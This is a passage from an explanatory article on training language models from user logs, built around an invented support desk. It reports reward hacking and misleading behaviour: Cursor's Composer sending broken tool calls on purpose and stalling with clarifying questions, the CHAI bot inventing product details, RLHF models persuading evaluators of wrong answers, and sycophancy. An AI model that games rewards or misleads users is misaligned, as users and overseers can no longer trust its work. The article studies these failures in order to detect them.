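| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
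| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer counting silence as dislike. Several older methods also don't count it that way, and on two of the datasets, one of them had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM. The advantage over counting silence as dislike was largest when few users reacted. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers drew a reaction and 0.10 when 90% did.

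Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, the model scored 0.93 after training with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing method, and 0.84 with the reward model that counted silence as dislike.

In these experiments, the researchers started with complete ratings and simulated who would react and who would stay silent. According to their description, simulated users always acted on answers they liked, and the researchers then hid some of this positive feedback at random. This appears to be easier than the problem the method is meant to solve, in which people often copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk. The results show that the method can recover ratings hidden in this way, but not that it would work on a real log, where nobody has the complete ratings to check it against.

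### The same formula turned round

The formula also describes penalties:

recorded penalty = bad behaviour × detection.

Detection is 1 if somebody would notice bad behaviour and act on it. This gives four groups: bad behaviour that somebody caught, bad behaviour that nobody caught, good behaviour that somebody would have checked, and good behaviour that nobody would have checked. Only the first group can be identified from the recorded outcomes.

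If b is the chance that a chat contains a false promise and d is the chance of catching one, a chat without a complaint contains a false promise with probability

b(1 − d)/(1 − bd).

The absence of a complaint is weak evidence of honesty whenever detection is rare. For the whole log, b is 5% and d is 20%, which gives the 4.0% from the example. For late refunds, b is 25%, and the absence of a complaint lowers that only to 21%. If all the promises were vague ones with a 4% chance of being caught, the figure would fall only to 24%.

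One use of the formula corrects for good answers labelled as disliked because the user didn't copy them. The other corrects for the opposite mistake, where dishonest chats are labelled as honest because the user didn't complain.

ImplicitRM also relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for penalties. The first is that a user who copies an answer liked it. The equivalent here would be that every complaint is justified, but customers also complain about honest refusals. The second is that, for a given prompt and answer, whether the user likes the answer is independent of whether they act on it. An agent who makes false promises may save them for customers who seem unlikely to check, so the worst behaviour would be detected least often. Models can learn to do this too. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot behaved badly only with the 2% of simulated users who would reward it.

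### How Cursor's Composer avoided penalties

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, provides two well-documented examples of unpunished behaviour in a commercial system. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains it on the reactions of its users in a loop that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' interactions with the current version.
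2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The company calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and lowered the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Delays fell by 10.3%. All three are modest improvements, and Cursor published no margins of error.

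The first problem arose because Cursor originally excluded examples with invalid tool calls from Composer's training. Tool calls are the instructions Composer gives to do things such as read a file or run a command. An invalid call is weak evidence of how well a model can program, but excluding these examples meant that they never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to produce a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

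In an invented example where a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average. A broken call leads to no reward or penalty, so it scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The support desk would create the same loophole if it left out every chat that ended with a lost connection and then trained a model that could close a chat itself. It should therefore check whether the model's behaviour can cause a chat to be left out.

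The second problem was harder to see. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so many of these questions were probably fine. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking more of them, and the share of interactions in which Composer edited code fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the exact change.

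Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, also receives zero reward when it shows nothing, but in that case the company wanted it to hold back doubtful suggestions. Whether doing nothing should go unpenalised depends on what the user asked for. An agent that never makes edits is a bigger problem for a programmer who has requested one.

Counting how often Composer edited code revealed the second problem. Reading individual conversations might have missed it, because each clarifying question can look sensible on its own. A support desk could also count how often its model makes promises, asks questions, refuses requests and passes customers to a human agent. A sudden change in any of these rates after training is a reason to look more closely, even if no customer has complained.

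Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued to find such behaviours in a later model. Cursor trained the model in simulated coding sessions, watched for new habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used almost no tools except the terminal. The company also penalised it for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. This approach works for habits that somebody thinks to look for.

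### Errors that users can't see

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more loopholes to exploit, but they argue that real users also make cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas programmers with work to finish will object if it doesn't get done, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

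This is a good argument about failures that users notice. A programmer whose agent keeps asking questions instead of editing will eventually get annoyed, and one whose program crashes will ask for a correction. The argument is much weaker for a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, or a false promise that a customer never checks. The flawed edit stays in the code and the programmer sends no dissatisfied message, so the edit counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures. Cursor says it discovered even the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, so it didn't rely on users to report it.

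*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some older evidence on whether training for approval makes hidden errors more common. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's judgements. The researchers used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people judged a wrong output to be correct.

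| | Share of wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. When answering questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by hand could be fooled in the same way.

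Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models for the question task weren't given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an answer sounded, not whether it was right. The training code also cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the language model didn't have enough information to answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

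Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, the full passages and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour they had reproduced with the original set-up disappeared. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

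The faulty experiment still resembles the support desk in one respect. Its reward model judged answers without seeing the passage that would have exposed the errors, much as a customer rates a promise without seeing the payment system. The corrected experiment suggests that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the necessary information and its judge can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback creates incentives to mislead them, and that this has already happened in real products, most famously with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

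### Random audits

The desk can estimate how much bad behaviour it is missing by checking a random sample of the chats that nobody complained about. This also supplies the share of positive cases, which positive-unlabelled learning lacks. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random* (2018) notes that one can estimate this share by labelling a small random sample.

In the invented example, the desk audits 1,000 of the 9,900 chats without a complaint and finds about 40 false promises. That is 4%, which suggests about 400 in all 9,900. Adding the 100 that customers reported gives an estimated total of 500, of which the desk had been catching about 20%. Given sampling error, the rate of false promises in chats without a complaint could plausibly be between about 2.8% and 5.2%, which would mean the desk had been catching between about 16% and 26% of all false promises.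 Even at 26%, most false promises would go unreported.

With a known detection rate, the desk could count each caught promise as five, as in inverse propensity weighting. That would give the right total but include too many blatant promises, because most of the caught ones are blatant. The 40 promises from the audit are more useful examples of what customers miss.

The sample has to be random. If supervisors choose chats that look suspicious, they will find more false promises per hour, but they can't use the result to estimate the rate in the rest of the log. The desk can do both kinds of check as long as it keeps the results separate.

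Auditors also need more information than the customer had. An auditor who reads only the transcript sees the same reassuring sentence the customer saw and may well believe it. The desk should give auditors the payment records so they can check whether the refund went out by the promised date. As in the label check, they shouldn't see whether the agent marked the chat "resolved".

Auditors who miss false promises make detection look better than it is. If they recognise only 80% of the false promises in their sample, they will find 32 instead of 40. The desk would then estimate about 317 hidden promises instead of 400, and a detection rate of 24%. The desk can measure the auditors' error rate by mixing in some chats that it already knows contain false promises, including vague ones.

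An audit that finds no breaches limits how high the breach rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. If 1% of chats contained a breach, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean audits, the desk can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean audits gives this limit approximately. At a 1% rate, the 9,900 chats could still contain 99 breaches, which may be tolerable for late refunds but not for dangerous safety advice. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean audits, or 300 hours at six minutes each.

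Audits can change the incentives as well as measure the problem. Suppose the desk randomly audits 10% of the chats that would otherwise go unpunished, and the auditors recognise every false promise. The chance of catching a vague promise rises from 4% to 13.6% (4% + 0.1 × 96%), so the penalty needed to deter it falls from 7.5 to about 2.2. The chance of catching a blatant promise rises only from 36% to 42.4%. Audits therefore help most with the behaviour that customers are least likely to notice, because auditors pick chats at random.

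The desk can also use the results to clean its log. It now has 140 known false promises, 40 of which no customer reported, and 960 chats that auditors confirmed as honest. It can train a classifier on these and run it on the 8,900 unchecked chats, which still contain about 360 false promises. If the classifier removes 70% of the false promises and 5% of the honest chats, about 108 false promises remain in 8,221 chats, or 1.3%. These will tend to be the hardest to recognise, so the desk should audit a random sample of the cleaned data before training on it.

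The audits, like the label checks, need repeating once a new model starts answering customers, because it may make different false promises that customers notice less often.

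## Training on the log and testing the result

After auditing its log, the invented support desk can choose a method for training on it. The simplest method copies the agents, and the others aim to improve on them. Each method depends on an assumption about the labels, and the methods fail in different ways when their assumptions are wrong.

### Copying the chats that went well

In filtered imitation, the desk keeps the successful chats and trains a model to write what the agents wrote in them. Let y be 1 for a successful chat and 0 for any other. Training maximises

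Σ y × log π(a | s),

where the sum covers every agent's message a in the log, and s is the conversation before it. Multiplying by zero removes the failed chats, while every message in a successful chat counts equally, even a mistaken one.

Suppose agents give the wrong instructions in 30% of chats about a particular fault. Half of those customers solve the problem anyway, compared with 90% of customers who get the right instructions. Wrong instructions then appear in 19% of the successful chats, so a model that copies these chats will give wrong instructions to nearly one customer in five.

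The model also learns the limits of whoever wrote the answers in the log. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to copy ChatGPT's answers in about 14,000 WildChat conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Scores for following instructions, for maths and coding, and for general knowledge also fell, and only creative writing improved. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B at many of these tasks, and nobody had removed the answers that users disliked. Removing those answers would have helped, but the rest would still have come from older models.

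Imitation also has a weakness in conversations where several approaches would achieve the same goal. Two doctors may ask a patient the same questions in a different order, and a model trained only to reproduce the next message treats one order as wrong. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Grounded in Reality* with a method called Learn-to-Ask, which they tested on 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each point in a conversation, a language model lists the information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The model in training gets a reward of 1 for a question aimed precisely at anything on the list, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question and 0 for an irrelevant one. It must also decide whether to continue or stop, and if that decision is wrong, it gets no reward even for a good question.

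Training more than tripled a 7-billion-parameter model's share of perfectly targeted questions, and the model also learned to end conversations correctly over 92% of the time. The researchers work at Alibaba, which put a model trained this way into a large medical service and reports that it outperformed human experts in the company's own evaluations. The reward depends on what pharmacists chose to ask, so the model gets no reward for asking a question they habitually forget. Wei and colleagues also had to keep generic items such as pregnancy off the lists, because a model could collect reward by asking about them in every conversation.

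### Learning the value of each reply

Offline reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. It trains a model to estimate Q(s, a), the expected result of sending reply a in conversation s. Q-learning, a common method, moves each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is any reward straight after the reply, s′ is the conversation once the customer has answered, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The "max" picks the most valuable next reply, a′. In a support chat r is usually 0 until the end, so the value of an early message comes from the best continuation.

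This lets a model combine a good opening from one chat with a good ending from another. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* that pure imitation can't do this reliably and reproduces success only occasionally.

The "max" is also the method's main weakness. Suppose ten replies that no agent has ever sent would each resolve 50% of chats. The model has no evidence about them, so its estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points in either direction. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 81%. A familiar reply that resolves 65% of chats then looks worse, even if the model has estimated its rate perfectly.

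A model that could talk to customers would send the overrated reply, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Training on a fixed log doesn't allow this correction, and the formula carries the error back into the values of earlier messages.

The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to the log. Training then maximises

average value − β × KL(π ‖ p),

where p is a model that imitates the log, KL measures how far the new policy π departs from it, and β sets the price of departing. The solution multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(value/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an invented example with three possible replies:

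| Reply | Old probability | Estimated success | New probability, β = 0.1 | New probability, β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The usual one | 60% | 60% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| A less common one | 39.9% | 70% | 63% | 0.15% |
| One that agents almost never send | 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 99.85% |

When β is 0.1, the model moves towards the less common reply, for which there is plenty of evidence, but at 0.02 it puts almost all its probability on a reply that agents sent about ten times in 10,000 chats. A high β is safer, but it stops the model from adopting a rare reply that really is better.

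### Two early attempts

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied offline reinforcement learning to negotiations in which crowdworkers played the buyers and sellers of goods from 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. Its bot played the seller. The language model GPT-2, trained on the negotiations, proposed five messages and five prices, and a separate model estimated the value of all 25 combinations. The bot chose only from these combinations, which kept its messages close to human language. One version also lowered the estimated value of replies that weren't in the log, and another discouraged unusual prices.

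Each version negotiated 200 times with each of five buyer bots. The language model alone closed 33% of sales and earned an average of 21% of the asking price, counting failed negotiations as zero. The best version of CHAI closed 89% and earned 67%. An older system with hand-written message categories earned almost as much, 66%, but closed fewer sales. Sixteen people who tried three of the bots found CHAI more coherent and human-like than the language model.

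Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward did not encourage CHAI to be truthful. In one conversation in the paper, it told a buyer that it had bought a phone new from an Apple store and used it for only a month. The advertisement didn't mention either detail.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 45,000 pairs of messages and replies from their conversations with people. They trained a new chatbot on this data, rewarding signs of enjoyment such as laughter and positive wording, and used a KL penalty to keep it close to an existing language model. They also calculated each future value several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and used the lowest result to counteract the overestimation caused by the "max".

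Eighty crowdworkers then rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. Ordinary Q-learning scored 8.7. It had learned to exploit a reward for asking questions by asking only questions, in barely grammatical sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The best version with the KL penalty scored 12.2, but the original language model, without reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. The trained chatbots did draw more laughter and positive wording from people, which was the goal of the training, even though people rated their conversations lower. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the chatbots to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

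### Estimating values in rounds

Newer methods avoid the "max" by collecting fresh data between rounds of training. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, describe a version from Meta called IterPO:

1. The company gives the current model to some users and records the conversations and their outcomes.
2. It trains a value model to predict the final outcome from the conversation so far and the next reply.
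3. The language model writes several replies to each recorded conversation. Training makes the ones that the value model scores above the group's average more likely.
4. The company releases the new model to some users and starts again.

The value model learns from real outcomes rather than from other estimates, and training with it doesn't require simulated customers. Jiang and colleagues prove that training with this model improves the whole conversation if, at every point, the new model's reply is on average at least as good as the old model's, assuming the old model finishes the conversation in both cases. The proof also assumes that the value model's estimates are correct.

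In practice they are reliable only for replies that the log covers well. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest randomly varying the tone, length or use of emoji during data collection. This requires a correction because the replies no longer come from the model's normal behaviour. They also advise against running many rounds of improvement on one batch of data, since the model soon starts writing replies that the batch doesn't cover.

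IterPO beat the alternatives in six kinds of negotiation, all between language models. Jiang and colleagues present the method as suited to live products but don't report a trial with real customers.

Hong and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in a log with generated conversations. They gave a language model a finished conversation and had it suggest what the agent should have said at some earlier point. A second model wrote how the conversation would have continued, and a third estimated the outcome. Agents trained on the enlarged log did better with real people, both at mental health support and at persuading them to donate to charity. The new continuations are still guesses. Ordinary language models made the other person too agreeable, so the researchers trained one model on real conversations and another on only the least successful quarter of them, to imitate difficult people.

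### Learning from the customer's next message

The methods so far use only the result of a conversation, but a user's replies can also show what the model got wrong. For example, a customer might write "I said the blue cable."

Kleine Buening and colleagues use such messages without labelling them. Their method, called self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model often gives a better answer once it has seen the user's reaction. For each logged exchange, it works like this:

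1. The model calculates how likely it was to write each token in the logged answer.
2. It repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt.
3. Training makes the tokens that became more likely more common in future, and the others less common.

The adjustment for each token is

log(probability with the next message) − log(probability without it).

In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet, gets the answer "YES, water is wet", and complains that they asked for only YES or NO. If seeing this complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 90% and lowers that of the next token from 40% to 2%, the adjustments are +0.25 and −3.0, so the model mainly learns to stop after "YES". An outcome label would have penalised the entire answer, including "YES".

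Training on the same 14,000 conversations that had damaged Qwen3-4B through imitation now raised its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, although its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved on everything. These conversations were a selection of about 3% of WildChat, chosen because users had reacted to the answers. A random selection of the same size helped less:

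| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Random conversations | Conversations with reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Maths and coding | 14.0 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 62.4 | 63.3 |

The gains were modest, but they required no ratings, reward model or annotators. When the next message changed the subject, the adjustments were close to zero, so most irrelevant messages did little harm.

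The method assumes that the model understands the user's reaction and that the user wants something worth providing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to push the model into bad behaviour. A user who objects to a justified refusal would teach the model to refuse less. At the support desk, a customer's "Great, thank you!" could reinforce the false promise that prompted it.

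### What to leave out

Three other projects filter reactions before training on them. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reconstruct the chatbot's side of WildChat conversations, then rewrite answers in light of what the user said next. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. The training prompts also included a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their earlier conversations.

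*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called UNO, which turns each complaint into rules, such as "use non-technical language", and groups similar cases. The model then predicts the rules without seeing the complaints. If its predictions are close, UNO uses that group to train an expert add-on. If they are far off, the complaints may contain something new or may be nonsense, and the model can't distinguish the two. UNO instead uses such a group to train a critic that suggests revisions to a draft answer, so the questionable data don't directly change how the model writes its first draft.

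The third method, SLIFT, comes from *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It splits each message into parts and sorts them into three groups. A correction that any valid answer must satisfy changes the model's default behaviour for everyone. An optional preference goes to a second add-on, which determines whether the preference suits the next user's request. SLIFT leaves out anything without a clear lesson, such as an unrelated request.

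| Method | Source of feedback | What the method filters out | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided rewrites (Jin and colleagues) | WildChat | Rewrites that score below the original, and poor-quality examples | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose from 32.5% to 52.0% |
| UNO | Simulated users | Sessions without usable feedback | Average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 64.3 to 66.9 |
| SLIFT | Simulated users | Parts of messages without a clear lesson | Average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 55.9 |
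| SLIFT | WildChat | The same | Win rate of Ministral3-14B against the original answers rose by 1.1 points |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that results with simulated users are too optimistic. Li and colleagues found that 97% of first reactions from simulated users were relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% of those from real users.

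Filtering made a large difference. Without it, Jin and colleagues' rewrites improved the win rate by only 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues trained two models on UNO's rewrites with standard methods, leaving out UNO's groups and critics, and the models scored below their untrained versions in 10 of 16 comparisons. SLIFT got worse on both simulated and real feedback when optional preferences changed the default behaviour. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model gets worse when it learns one user's wish for a vegan recipe as a general rule.

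Some of the improvement also came from the filters rather than from users' reactions. When Jin and colleagues had the model write new answers without seeing the reactions, but otherwise trained it in the same way, the win rate still reached 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 points therefore didn't depend on what users had said. UNO's filter has a different drawback. It treats some of the most valuable feedback as suspect, because a model is least able to predict complaints about faults that nobody knew existed.

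Language models judged most of these results. Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to compare answers, and these people preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's 73% of the time. None of the projects checked whether users were better off later, so the support desk would still need its seven-day label.

### Training on live reactions

Cursor's Tab model trains on accepted and rejected suggestions. It runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. It receives as many requests in about two seconds as there are chats in the invented desk's log.

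One way to reduce unwanted suggestions is to put a filter in front of the model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which used 11 facts about the situation to calculate a score and showed nothing if it was below 15%. Cursor changed the suggestion model itself with a policy gradient:

direction of change = average of [reward × gradient of log π(a | s)].

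The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make suggestion *a* more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. The average is correct only for on-policy data. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The version that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 40 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 40 of 79, and rejections would fall from 60 to 39. Cursor doesn't report the actual acceptance rate or whether the code was any better.

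Jackson and colleagues explain in their report on the coding agent Composer that live training is noisy and needs large batches, even with fresh data. They add that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A desk with 3,500 chats a year has too few for live training and should train in occasional rounds instead.

### Testing on later chats and new customers

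Before releasing anything, the desk should test the model on chats kept out of training. The desk should not pick these chats at random. If a faulty update led to 60 nearly identical chats in one week, a random split would put some in training and some in the test, and the model could do well on the test by memorizing the ones in training.

The desk could instead set aside its last three months, about 800 chats, and every chat from a tenth of its customers. The later chats would show whether the model handles new products and questions, and the chats from the set-aside customers would show whether it works for people whose habits it hasn't learned. Jin and colleagues did something similar for 100 test users, holding back each person's last five conversations and using the earlier ones to describe their tastes. Their method tests whether a model serves a known user well later, but shows little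 about how well it serves a new one.

These chats are good for checking a value model. If it gives 100 of them an 80% chance of success, about 80 should have succeeded. They are less useful for checking the new policy, because no customer has seen its replies. One correction gives more weight to logged chats that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the agents were, but each message multiplies the chat's weight. If the new policy is twice as likely as the agents to write each of ten messages, that chat counts 1,024 (2¹⁰) times.

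A language model can also grade the new replies. The grader must be a different model from the reward model used in training, because the policy was trained to score well on that one. Li and colleagues left a competing method out of their comparison for this reason.

The desk should also test for the side effects that other projects have found:

- False promises: invent 300 customers with late refunds, give the model their payment records, and count the promises that the records contradict.
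- Flattery: have customers insist on the wrong cause of a fault, and count how often the model agrees.
- Repetition: compare the variety of the model's replies with the agents'.
- Lost skills: test tasks that the log doesn't cover, because Qwen3-4B became worse at maths and coding while its overall helpfulness improved.
- Harm to small groups: report results separately for groups such as owners of the oldest printers, whom an average would hide.

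### Randomised comparisons

Only a live trial shows how customers respond. The desk should randomly assign each customer to the old or new system and keep them on it throughout the trial. If it assigned individual chats instead, one customer could get advice from both systems in the same week, and the desk couldn't tell which system's advice had fixed the problem.

The main outcome in the test should be one that the desk didn't use in training. A model trained on the seven-day label may have learned to discourage customers from writing again, and the survey a month later could reveal this. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o relied on much the same kinds of feedback as its training, and missed the problem.

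The trial would be more informative with a third group of customers, who would talk to a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats. Without this group, the desk could credit its labels with an improvement that came from the extra text, as the eBay researchers might have done with their star ratings.

Testing for a five-point difference would take the desk nearly 14 months. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it needs 1,600 answers per group, which means 4,000 chats with two groups and 80% of customers answering the survey. It could test for a ten-point difference in about a quarter of that time, but would then probably miss a smaller one. If the desk can't wait, it can show agents the model's replies as drafts, which also limits the damage a bad model can do.

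### When the model writes the next log

After release, the model produces part of the log that its successor will learn from, which can be useful. Both UNO and SLIFT generally improved further after a second round of training on feedback about the updated model, although the users were simulated.

Repeated training can also magnify a small error in the labels. Suppose warm and plain replies solve problems equally often, but 70% of warm replies are labelled successes and only 60% of plain ones. If the first model gives equal numbers of each, and each new model learns to copy the last model's successes, every round multiplies the ratio of warm to plain replies by 70/60. After one round, 54% of replies are warm, a change that would be easy to miss. After ten rounds, 82% are.

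The log changes in less visible ways too. If the model passes difficult chats to agents, its success rate rises and theirs falls, even if neither has become better or worse. Complaints may become rarer because the model is better, as Wang and colleagues expect, or because customers have given up complaining. Jin and colleagues predict that people will give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it. And if agents rely on the model's suggestions, as the best agents at the software firm Brynjolfsson studied increasingly did, they may stop adding their own solutions.

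The desk can limit these effects by recording which person or model version wrote each message. It should reserve a small random share of chats for agents who don't use the model, and compare every new version with those chats as well as with the last version. Without them, the desk eventually couldn't tell what its customers' outcomes would be without the model. It should also keep some of the original human chats in each round of training.

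### When to stop

The desk should work through these checks in order, and go no further if one of them fails:

1. Confirm permission for every chat. If the remaining chats no longer represent the customers whom the model will serve, don't train.
2. Compare the labels with a hand-checked sample, separately for each kind of reply. If they favour the worse reply, fix the labels first.
3. Look for requests with too few examples or only one kind of reply. Leave those requests to agents.
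4. Audit the cleaned log. If it contains more bad behaviour than the desk would accept from an agent, don't copy it.
5. Train by filtered imitation, and train a second model on random chats. If the first is no better on later chats and new customers, don't move on to a method that relies more heavily on the labels.
6. Run the side-effect tests. If the new model does worse on a serious one, don't release it, whatever its average score.
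7. Start a randomised trial with a small share of customers, and decide in advance what result would end it. If the independent outcome gets worse, go back to the old system.
8. Before the next round, check that the desk still has recent chats that the model didn't influence. If it has none, collect some before training again.
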